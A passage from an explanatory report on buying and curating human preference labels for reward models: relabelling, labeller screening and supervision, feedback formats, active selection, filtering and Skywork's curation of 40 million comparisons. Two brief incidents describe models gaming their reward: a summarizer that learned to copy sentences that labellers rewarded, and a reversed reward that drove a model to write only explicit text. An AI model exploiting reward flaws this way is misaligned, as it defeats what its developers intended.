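Chen and Bowman's team also tried a compromise using 12,000 labels in total. They labelled 10,000 examples once and trained a model on them. They then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples where the model's prediction differed most from the given label. This beat labelling 12,000 examples once each by an average of 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the task. When they chose the examples to relabel at random, results on all four tasks were worse than with no relabelling.

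On the sentiment task, about 57% of the examples that this method selected had a wrong label. The researchers varied the split on that task and got the best result by labelling 8,000 examples and relabelling 2,000.

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) describes an algorithm that chooses at each step whether to relabel an old example or label a new one. For each example, it combines the model's prediction with any existing labels, weighted by how reliable each labeller seems. It then selects the examples with the lowest combined confidence for labelling. In a small test with simulated labellers and robot sensor data, this method did at least as well at every noise rate as labelling only new examples. Goh and Mueller conclude that relabelling appears "vital" when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

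The team's 25% noise rate is above that threshold, but the evidence for the threshold is limited. The test began with 500 labelled examples and had only 1,500 more to choose from. The two approaches also used different rules for picking examples, so some of the gain may come from the better rule.

Asking the same person again is easier to organize than asking someone else. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, reserved 20% of a fixed labelling budget for this and reported higher accuracy. Their simulated labeller errs independently each time, so a second label often corrects the first. Real people tend to repeat their opinions, so asking them again would correct slips but not misunderstandings.

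Relabelling can also add errors when labellers share a bias. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better, but labellers choose it only 40% of the time. Two further labellers will both overturn a correct first label 36% of the time, but a wrong one only 16% of the time. A reward model that has learned to favour length will flag these correct labels as suspicious. A team that suspects such a bias should send flagged comparisons to experts or to people with better instructions.

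### What preference data can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from classification, where an example usually has a correct answer. Preference datasets have supplied only partial tests.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either the majority's choice or every individual label for the same comparisons. Training on the majority's choice gave 66.3% accuracy on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for training on every label. The test sets had only 500 comparisons each, too few to distinguish such small gaps from chance.

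These models differed more clearly in their confidence, in the direction Cheng and colleagues predict. On MultiPref comparisons where labellers agreed, the model trained on votes gave the chosen response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label. It was also more confident when most labellers had called the comparison a tie (66% compared with 58%). Votes may therefore suit questions where one answer is better, while individual labels keep more of the uncertainty on matters of taste.

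Gooding and Mansoor tested whether to keep only the comparisons on which people agree. From the summarization data, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a representative range of agreement, and one selected at random. The reward model trained on the representative range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst.

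The scores of the reward model trained on the high-agreement set still matched experts' ratings of factual consistency much better than those of the model trained on the range, which did better on whether a summary was well organized and included the important points. Discarding every disagreement, as in the two-label plan above, could therefore leave a reward model with too few examples of subtle differences. However, the training sets were small, close to the size below which reward models barely learn.

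None of these experiments compares one label on each of many preference comparisons with several labels on each of fewer. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one randomly chosen label from each MultiPref comparison to imitate typical RLHF data collection, but typical practice may not be the best use of money. A team could run the missing test without buying new labels, because MultiPref keeps all four labels for each comparison. It could train one reward model on 7,500 comparisons with one label each and another on 2,500 with three labels each, then test both on the remaining comparisons. To reflect its own prices, the team would adjust the two sizes so that both sets cost the same.

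### Where one label isn't enough

Some uses of labels require several per comparison even when single labels are best for training, such as a test set on which people will read the model's mistakes individually. If a quarter of single labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time will disagree with 30% of them, and the label will be wrong in three out of four of those disagreements. Someone reading the model's apparent mistakes would mostly be reading labelling errors. With the majority vote of nine independent labellers, the label would be wrong in about a third of disagreements.

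When two reward models are being compared, though, random label errors don't favour either one, so a larger test set with single labels can be the better purchase, subject to the same break-even rule. The team could add a second label to each of its 4,000 ordinary test comparisons, and a third wherever the first two differ. That would cost $22,000, less than 4% of its budget, and would also let the team estimate how often its labellers agree.

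A test set can also use extra judgments to compare more responses to each prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated this with a fixed number of judgments. Comparing more responses made the test better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but did not significantly improve its predictions of reinforcement learning results.

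Checking individual labellers also requires some overlap between labellers, or comparisons whose correct answers are known. Overlap alone is inefficient because the other labellers make mistakes too. If they are right 75% of the time, a 10-point difference in one labeller's accuracy changes that labeller's rate of agreement with them by only 5 points. After 100 shared comparisons, the estimate of a labeller's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points. With 100 known answers, the standard error is about 4 points, and the team can use the same answers to check everyone.

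On contested questions, the team needs to know how opinion is split. Gooding and Mansoor show two pairs of summaries that 22 people judged. The judges split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. With one label per pair, the reward model's training data would not show this difference. Even three labels often hide a division, because three people will agree by chance on a quarter of comparisons where opinion is evenly split.

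Estimating how labelers split on a comparison, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, takes about 25 labels. At $4 per label, collecting that many for each of 100 ordinary comparisons would cost the team about $10,000, not counting preparation. The team could choose comparisons that raise policy questions, such as when the model should refuse a request or how bluntly it should correct a user. If labelers split 13 to 12 on one of these, the developer will have to decide what the model should do.

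## Choosing labellers and how carefully they work

How often labels are right depends on who the labellers are, what instructions they follow and how much time they take. OpenAI learned this from two projects on summarizing text, both of which used Reddit posts. It supervised the labellers loosely in the first project and closely in the second.

### From fast labels to close supervision

In the earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected labels while the model was still training so that people could judge its latest summaries. The labelling company Scale AI always had at least 1,000 requests waiting and had to return answers quickly. For each post, a labeller followed a few lines of instructions to pick the best of four summaries.

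After 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The instructions penalized false statements but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Labellers can also check for copying quickly, and the researchers suspect that some checked for little else.

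Scale AI tried to catch careless workers with hidden test questions, but these used text from the original model. As training changed the model's writing, workers could tell the tests from the real work. Also, by the time a worker failed a test, some of their labels might already have been used in training.

In a related experiment on writing cheerful text, a programming error reversed the reward. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a training run.

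*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes what the team changed the following year. The team sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the work before training. The researchers first judged many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labellers, and only then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labellers took paid training and had to reach a minimum speed and agreement rate. After that, 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room or at office hours, and they were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by skimming.

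The two projects' agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The last two rows of this table therefore show where each rate falls on a scale from guessing to full agreement.

| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers agree | 61% | 73% |
| A researcher and a labeller agree | 38% | 77% |
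| Two researchers, adjusted for guessing | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller, adjusted for guessing | 17% | 54% |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. The labellers went from far below that level to slightly above it. The 77% comes from a subset of comparisons. The estimate for all the training data is 73%, which is still 46% after the adjustment. The later project's summaries were also much better, though that project used larger language models too.

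Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. Some of the difference may be due to politeness, but many disagreements probably came from a missed detail or a different reading of the instructions.

The team dismissed its least reliable labellers, but leaving their labels out of training did not improve the reward model. The signal rule may explain this result. If all labels have equal weight, adding a few from a less reliable person helps as long as that person's signal (1 − 2e, where e is their noise rate) is more than half that of the others. For example, when the others are right 75% of the time, labels from anyone who is right more than 62.5% of the time still help.

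### Screened contractors and a lightly screened crowd

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 contractors because they wanted close communication with people doing the work full time. To screen candidates, the researchers compared each candidate's rankings with their own and checked whether the candidate recognized sensitive text, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts.

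Screening did not visibly raise agreement. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while people from the same vendors who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group produced none of the training data and may have judged easier comparisons. The test was also mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful answers, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

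Careful labellers can also pass on a flaw in their instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. The trained model then hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspect this instruction caused the hedging.

Anthropic supervised its labellers much less when it collected HH-RLHF. It recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, and Anthropic kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. It chose them this way because it expected good writers to be good judges, and because reading a few conversations was easier than checking labels. It also expected varied data from a crowd to be about as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The workers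 wrote the prompts too, so paying them for labels also widened the range of prompts in the data.

Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

The value of raising labellers' agreement with researchers from 63% to 77% depends on how reliable the researchers are. If the researchers are always right, then under the signal rule a label at 77% agreement is worth 4.3 labels at 63%. If they are only as reliable as the labellers, it is worth 2.1. People may agree less about open-ended conversations than about summaries, so the difference between these projects doesn't measure the effect of supervision alone.

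Supervision is mostly a fixed cost, so it suits large orders. Suppose the hypothetical team spends $24,000 training 40 labellers for 20 hours each at $30 an hour, and $60,000 on a supervisor. The remaining $516,000 of its $600,000 budget buys 86,000 ordinary comparisons instead of 100,000. Under the signal rule, the team breaks even if supervision cuts the noise rate from 25% to 23%. With a total budget of $100,000, the same supervision would leave only $16,000 for comparisons, and even perfect labels wouldn't make up for the loss.

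### Recent public datasets

Developers publish little about how they collect preferences today. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent sets of human preferences released for model training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers had to write a reason for each choice. NVIDIA used the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. At the hypothetical team's prices, an ordinary comparison with three to five labels would cost between $14 and $22.

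HelpSteer3-Preference is larger than HelpSteer2, with over 40,000 comparisons, and includes more tasks in science, coding and languages other than English. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained reward models in the same way on many public datasets. The HelpSteer3 model averaged 68.2 on seven benchmarks, and the HelpSteer2 model averaged 63.6. HelpSteer3's size and breadth may explain this gap just as well as its labels.

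The same tests included a reward model trained on 100,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. It averaged only 61.7, but on a benchmark of Arena visitors' choices it scored 69.4, ahead of HelpSteer3's 65.5. Paid labellers working to detailed instructions were therefore a better source for most of the benchmarks, but not for predicting what Arena visitors would choose.

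### What guidance and tools add

The Skywork researchers also tested how much careful labelling helps. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 and had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

| What the labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus written guidance for each comparison | 72.1 | 1.1 |
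| The full protocol, including search and code-checking tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

An AI model wrote the guidance, which described the task, the qualities a good answer should have and how to choose between the responses. Under the full protocol, labellers had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They could consult chatbots but remained responsible for the final choice.

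The 0.4-point gain is weak evidence that bare labelling helped, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain by those earlier differences, but it comes from one round of labelling. The full protocol also combined several tools, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Several of the benchmarks test whether answers are correct, which favours labellers who look things up.

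Across the whole project, each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The cost was low partly because some of the researchers labelled comparisons without pay. This range doesn't show how much more the full protocol costs than labelling alone, but a buyer can work out how much extra they could afford.

The hypothetical team pays $30 an hour, so a $4 label covers eight minutes of work. If checking doubles the time, an ordinary comparison costs $10 instead of $6, and the noise rate must fall from 25% to below 18% to justify the extra cost. If checking triples the time, the cost rises to $14 and the noise rate must fall below 12%.

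Another Skywork result suggests where such a fall is possible. People working without AI tools matched the project's verified labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. If the verified labels were always right, the noise rate on objective questions would be 19%, and eliminating that noise would justify paying 2.6 times as much for each comparison. On subjective questions, much of the disagreement may come from differences in taste, which a search engine can't resolve. The team should therefore try the full protocol first on questions about facts, code and mathematics.

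### Which form of feedback to ask for

A choice between two responses is the simplest kind of feedback, but labellers can also rate, rank, correct or comment on responses.

| Form | What it adds | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which response is better | Gives no reason and no size of difference |
| Graded choice | How much better it is | People use the scale differently |
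| Rating of one response | A score without a second response | Standards differ and drift |
| Ranking of several | Many comparisons from one prompt | The comparisons overlap |
| Correction | What a better response looks like | Takes skill and writing time |
| Written comment | What is wrong, or why one is better | Harder to use in training |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked a response | Gives very little detail |

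Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them. Good labellers used different parts of the scale, and careless ones could avoid detection by giving everything a 7 or 8. Labellers' standards also changed as the model improved, so the same score changed meaning over time. In tests with artificial data, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

Graded choices avoid some of these problems because the labeller always has another response to compare with. Lambert describes five-point scales, which allow a tie, and eight-point scales, which don't. For training, developers often reduce the grade to which response the labeller preferred. The grade is still useful for finding close calls, but the summarization team found that keeping its less confident labels worked better than discarding them.

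Rankings save reading time. Suppose a labeller needs one minute to read a prompt and one minute to read each response. If we ignore the time spent deciding, in ten hours the labeller can compare one pair of responses for each of 200 prompts, or rank four responses for each of 120 prompts. Each ranking contains six comparisons, so ranking produces 720 comparisons instead of 200, but covers 80 fewer prompts.

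Those 720 comparisons contain less information than 720 separate ones. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify the order. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training examples. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together during training solved the problem.

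Corrections and comments can help when responses have different faults. If one summary is inaccurate and another omits the main point, careful labellers can disagree about which is worse, but they are more likely to agree that both faults exist. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggest asking labellers to describe the problem or correct the response. A correction also provides a new comparison between the original and improved responses, and an example of good writing to imitate.

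To limit the writing, the hypothetical team could ask labellers for a one-sentence reason on 5% of comparisons. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, 5,000 reasons would cost $5,000. The team could use them to check whether labellers chose an answer because it was correct or because it was longer, and then improve the instructions, even if it never trained on the reasons.

### Running a contract

Lambert writes that label vendors have a limited supply of good workers and favour large or well-known customers. Some offer discounts on the first batches to win business. He reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms may forbid the buyer from publishing the data, so a team that wants to release a dataset has to negotiate permission before signing.

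Developers may also have to reserve labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone the work if their model is late. The labellers then have to compare answers from a model that the developer no longer wants to improve.

In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. This requires the buyer to train on each batch and test the result within days. A team that waits until the data arrives to build its training system can't tell the vendor what to change.

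A budget of $500,000 spread evenly over six weeks is about $83,000 a week, enough for nearly 14,000 ordinary comparisons at $6 each. If the buyer discards half of the first two weekly batches and a tenth of the other four, it loses 23% of the data and pays $7.83 for each comparison it keeps. If the discard rates stayed the same, collecting only 3,000 comparisons in each of the first two weeks and the rest later would cut the loss to about 13% and the price per kept comparison to about $6.90.

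The researchers should label part of the first batch themselves, as OpenAI's summarization team did, because their own disagreements reveal gaps in the instructions. They should also keep checking whether the labellers' standards are changing. OpenAI's team did this by including the same kind of comparison in most batches and tracking how often labellers preferred one source of summaries to the other. A change in that rate would have suggested that standards were shifting, but it stayed about the same.

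The method of payment also affects how carefully labellers work. A labeller who earns $4 per label makes $30 an hour by spending eight minutes on each and $120 an hour by spending two. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush but creates an incentive to work slowly, so the buyer needs to monitor speed as well as quality. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, a freelancing site where it could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

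### Experts and chatbots

Label prices now vary widely. In 2025, Skywork's most expensive labels cost about $0.70. A label that takes an attorney six minutes at the advertised rate of $400 an hour costs $40, or 57 times as much. Greater accuracy can't justify that difference on an ordinary question that a careful non-expert answers correctly 75% of the time, because by the signal rule even a perfect label is worth only four of the non-expert's labels.

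Expert labels are worth much more when non-experts are close to guessing. If non-experts are right 55% of the time on a legal question, one perfect label is worth 100 of theirs under the rule. If they consistently prefer the answer that sounds more confident, no number of their labels will help. The team can find such questions by giving experts and ordinary labellers the same small sample before deciding whom to hire.

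Developers might save money by having non-experts use chatbots instead of hiring experts. The Skywork researchers found that AI models with search tools were often better than their human labellers at checking specialist facts, mathematics and code. But different models had strong biases of their own, and the researchers prohibited labellers from relying on them completely. If a labeller pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice, the developer has paid a person for AI feedback.

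Checking agreement between labellers can make this problem worse, because two people who copy the same chatbot will agree almost every time and look like the best labellers on the team. To find them, the team can include 20 comparisons that experts know popular chatbots get wrong. Someone who copies a chatbot will get nearly all of these wrong. Honest labellers may also find them difficult, so the team should compare each person's score with the others' before accusing anyone.

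### Whose judgment the model learns

Selecting labellers for agreement with researchers can exclude careful people whose preferences differ. Suppose the researchers and 70% of candidates prefer short answers, the other 30% prefer detailed ones, and this difference decides a quarter of the comparisons in the screening test. Candidates who prefer short answers agree with the researchers 85% of the time throughout the test. Those who prefer detail agree 15% of the time on the comparisons that depend on length and 85% of the time on the rest.

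The candidates who like short answers then score 85% overall, and those who prefer detail score 67.5%. A cutoff of 75% would exclude nearly all of the second group. The remaining labellers would agree more often, and the reward model would predict their choices better, but it would learn nothing from 30% of the candidates. A fairer test would use only comparisons in which one answer has a clear fault, such as a false statement or an ignored instruction.

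Strict instructions can have the same effect after hiring. The Skywork researchers acknowledge that their guidelines made labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Their labellers also prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide.

OpenAI surveyed labellers who worked on its summarization project and on InstructGPT. The surveys were small and voluntary, but they show how much the workforce can change within one company.

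| | Summarization (21 people) | InstructGPT (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties | 74% under 35 |
| University degree | 85% | 89% |

No one in the InstructGPT survey was 65 or older. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers all lived in the United States, because spot checks suggested that work from the wider international pool was worse. About 20 people produced most of the early data, so a few individuals' habits could have a large influence.

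Ouyang and colleagues write that their model learned the preferences of a particular group of labellers, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged prompts from OpenAI's customers. None of these groups represents everyone the model affects. The researchers couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the groups whose sensitive topics they felt able to recognize.

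They also tested how well the reward model predicted the preferences of new labellers, by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% on labellers from the training groups. The small drop suggests that the model had not merely memorized individuals' tastes. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict the preferences of people unlike them, such as retired people in Brazil.

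Some public datasets include a wider range of people. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with information about who they are and what they want from a model. Community Alignment has nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Developers can use such data to check whether a reward model serves some groups worse than others, although a few dozen people can't represent a whole country.

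The hypothetical team could run this check on its own users. Suppose 10% of its 4,000 test comparisons come from people over 65. The standard error of the reward model's accuracy on those comparisons is about 2.5 percentage points, so the team could detect a large gap but not a small one. If the model predicts 70% of choices overall but only 58% of theirs, the team should recruit older labellers before it buys more labels from its current ones.

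## Choosing which comparisons to label, and which to leave to AI

A developer with a log of prompts and a model to write responses can prepare far more comparisons than it can pay people to judge, and a careful label costs about the same whether the comparison is obvious or instructive. The developer therefore has to decide which comparisons people should label, which an AI model can label, and which to discard.

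### Selecting comparisons before anyone labels them

Active selection uses the current reward model to choose what people label next. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, follow the usual steps:

1. People label a first batch, and the team trains a reward model on it.
2. The team prepares a large pool of unlabelled comparisons.
3. A formula estimates how much the reward model would learn from each one.
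4. People label the batch with the best score.
5. The team retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2.

The simplest way to score a comparison is by the reward model's uncertainty about it. If the model gives response A a 50% chance of winning, the label could go either way, but at 99% the label will almost certainly match the prediction and change the model little.

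Shen and colleagues prefer Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. For the weight on one feature, a comparison contributes

information = (difference in the feature)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins.

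| Comparison | Difference in the feature | p | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses, close call | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Different responses, some doubt | 2 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Very different responses, little doubt | 3 | 99% | 0.09 |

Uncertainty alone would select the close call, but the comparison with some doubt is 12 times as informative.

A good batch also has to be varied. The researchers use D-optimal design, in which they put the information a batch gives about all the weights into a matrix and look for the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and each comparison gives one unit of information about the weight of one of them. The determinant is then the product of the two totals. Two comparisons about length give 2 × 0 = 0, while one about each feature gives 1 × 1 = 1.

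One study tested eight ways of choosing which comparisons to label, including random choice, on prompts from HH-RLHF. Each round drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, formed 20,000 candidate comparisons and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. D-optimal design, with or without an adjustment for labels already collected, gave the best reward models and the most consistent results across five runs. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network built on a language model's fixed representations of the text.

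Comparing answers to different prompts usually improved efficiency further. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels in this experiment. It can compare a poem with tax advice, though people may find such a choice meaningless.

### Why uncertainty can mislead

An average prediction of 50% can mean two different things. If four reward models trained on the same data with different random starting points all predict 50%, the responses are probably a close match, and another label will teach the models little. If two predict 95% and two predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but a label would be strong evidence against two of them. Some methods select comparisons with this kind of disagreement, but that doesn't guarantee better results. D-optimal design beat one such method, BatchBALD.

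Human labellers are also least reliable on close calls, so selecting comparisons for uncertainty can raise the noise rate in the data. This is easy to miss when a reward model supplies the labels, because its labels are consistent.

Labelling only the comparisons a reward model is least sure about misses its confident mistakes. A model that has learned to favour length may give a long, wrong answer a 99% chance of beating a short, correct one. Uncertainty selection will leave that comparison unlabelled, and the error will persist through every round. A team should choose part of each batch at random to catch such cases. It also needs a randomly chosen test set, because accuracy on comparisons chosen for their difficulty doesn't show accuracy in ordinary use.

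Selection also costs money when candidates aren't free. The hypothetical team pays $2 to prepare an ordinary comparison and $4 to label it, so a randomly chosen comparison costs $6. If the team labels only one candidate in ten, it spends $20 on preparation and $4 on labeling, and the chosen comparison must be worth four random ones to justify the $24. If logs supply the prompts and a model writes both responses for a cent per candidate, the total falls to $4.10, and selection is worthwhile even if the chosen comparison is only slightly more useful than a random one.

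### Selecting the hardest comparisons after labelling

Selecting from comparisons that already have labels saves computing time but none of the money spent on labelling. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the hardest tenth of four public datasets. They measured difficulty using a language model already trained on preferences, giving each response a DPO score based on how much that training changed the response's probability. The smaller the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the harder the comparison.

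They then trained another language model with DPO on the selected comparisons. The table gives its win rates, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o and adjusted for length.

| Dataset | All the data | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

From a starting point of 2.6, a random tenth produced 91% to 95% of the improvement that the hardest tenth did. On the Skywork and RLHFlow data, random choice also beat all three rival selection methods in the study. A developer should compare any selection rule with random choice before paying to run it.

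Reward models gained more from selection. Training on the hardest tenth of the comparisons beat training on a random tenth by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, though using all the data was better on three of the four datasets. These are average scores, and on the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning fell much further, from 83.5% with all the data to 63.4% with a random tenth and 61.4% with the hardest tenth.

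Some comparisons that look hard may just be mislabeled. Qi and colleagues justify their method by assuming that the gap is never negative, and they describe negative gaps as undesirable. But they rank comparisons by the signed gap, not its absolute value, so those with negative gaps, where their model prefers the rejected response, come first. If the model prefers the rejected response in more than a tenth of all comparisons, the tenth they select will consist entirely of such cases.

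Those labels can't all have been wrong, or training on them would have failed. Many were probably correct where the selecting model was mistaken. A team using this method should have people check a sample of the top-ranked comparisons, because a disputed label can be the most useful in the dataset or the most harmful.

### An audit of public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used an independent reward model to check the labels in five public datasets. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model gave the chosen response the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. Its scores matched the labels more often on a dataset of code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot.

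The reward model makes mistakes too, so the disputed 20% to 30% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same reward model was right 84.7% of the time on RewardBench and matched 63.1% of people's choices on another benchmark. If the labels and the reward model were each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on 74.5% of comparisons (0.85² + 0.15²) and disagree on 25.5%, which is within the audit's range.

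In this example, discarding every disagreement would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels from 85% to 97%. But half of the discarded labels would be correct, and the team would lose 15% of its correct labels, mainly on comparisons that are difficult for the reward model. Filtering would also strengthen any bias that the labels and the reward model share, such as a preference for long answers.

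Djuhera and colleagues also show how filtering can narrow coverage. They built a mixture of 170,000 comparisons by keeping those whose prompts were well written and not very easy, and whose labels agreed with the reward model. They then removed those whose chosen response had a low score. In their breakdown of tasks related to following instructions, requests for information fell from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5% in the new mixture, and reasoning fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Average results across 14 tests improved slightly, but scores for following precise instructions and writing code fell.

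The researchers put back 17,000 of the discarded comparisons on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information and reasoning whose prompts were only of average quality. The final mixture was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave a higher average score with all eight language models they tested. With a Llama model, for example, the average rose from 54.0 to 56.0.

Developers should be especially careful when filtering prompts by quality. Prompts scored lower in the audit if they lacked context or left the user's intent unclear, but real users often write such prompts. A model needs feedback on them to learn when to ask a question and when to make a reasonable guess, so developers should compare the mix of topics, languages and writing styles before and after filtering.

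### Better responses instead of better labels

The quality of the responses can matter as much as the choice between them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that DPO would produce with perfect optimization:

new probability ∝ starting probability × (frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

Suppose a kind of answer is three times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. With β at 1, training triples its probability, before rescaling to make all the probabilities add up to 1. If excellent answers never appear in the data, training under this formula cannot favour them. In practice, models can generalise from similar answers, so the limit is less strict.

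The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt by quality. With UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised a length-adjusted chat score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst. When the chosen response was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected.

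In a further test, improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A model trained only to imitate the best responses scored 35.8, close to the 37.6 from a version of DPO that used the model's own latest answers as the rejected responses.

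A developer using DPO might therefore do better to pay for a strong response, written by a better model or corrected by an expert, than for a more reliable choice between two mediocre answers. The evidence comes from only one base model, and a reward model judged quality throughout. The evidence also applies less directly to training a separate reward model, which has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones.

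### How Skywork cut 40 million comparisons to 26 million

The Skywork researchers combined selection, filtering and AI labels on a much larger scale, gathering 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. AI models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of the comparisons.

In the first stage, the researchers built up about 1 million comparisons over eight rounds. People checked one set of labels, called gold, and AI models supplied another, called silver. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. When the model was right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, for example two at 75% and one at 95%.

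Several AI models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in their instructions. Each model judged each comparison more than once, and the researchers combined the answers within each model and then across models. This process directed new labels towards the reward model's known weaknesses and used each human label both to test the reward model and to guide the AI models.

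The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so comparisons without further human work. The researchers used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked labels. If the best model's preference matched the existing label, that label needed no new judgment. If it didn't, AI judges chose the label, again using human-labelled examples for reference. In a further check, a label had to match the preference of the model trained on human-checked labels and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model.

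The process kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the reversals it proposed, which means many of the discarded comparisons were usable with the opposite label. Adding these reversed comparisons raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The researchers caution that they didn't have the budget to examine the discarded comparisons thoroughly.

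In experiments on an earlier collection of 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small starting set didn't improve the reward model, while adding curated ones kept raising its score. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, or 1.8% of the collection, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

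The result shows that many of the comparisons added later brought much smaller gains, which fits the diminishing returns in earlier measurements. But a team that bought any 290,000 comparisons might not get the same result, because months of human checking had gone into the process that selected these.

The improved reward model also led to a better language model. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised a Llama model's average score on four tests from 33.2 to 40.9. The company's older reward model, with 27 billion parameters, raised it to only 34.4.

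### What the human labels added

In one round of the Skywork process, filtering by AI models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 point, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the AI models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. The gap grew over eight rounds.

| Data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| AI filtering without human guidance | 74.2 |
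| AI filtering without human guidance, plus reversed labels | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human labels and guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human labels and guidance, plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

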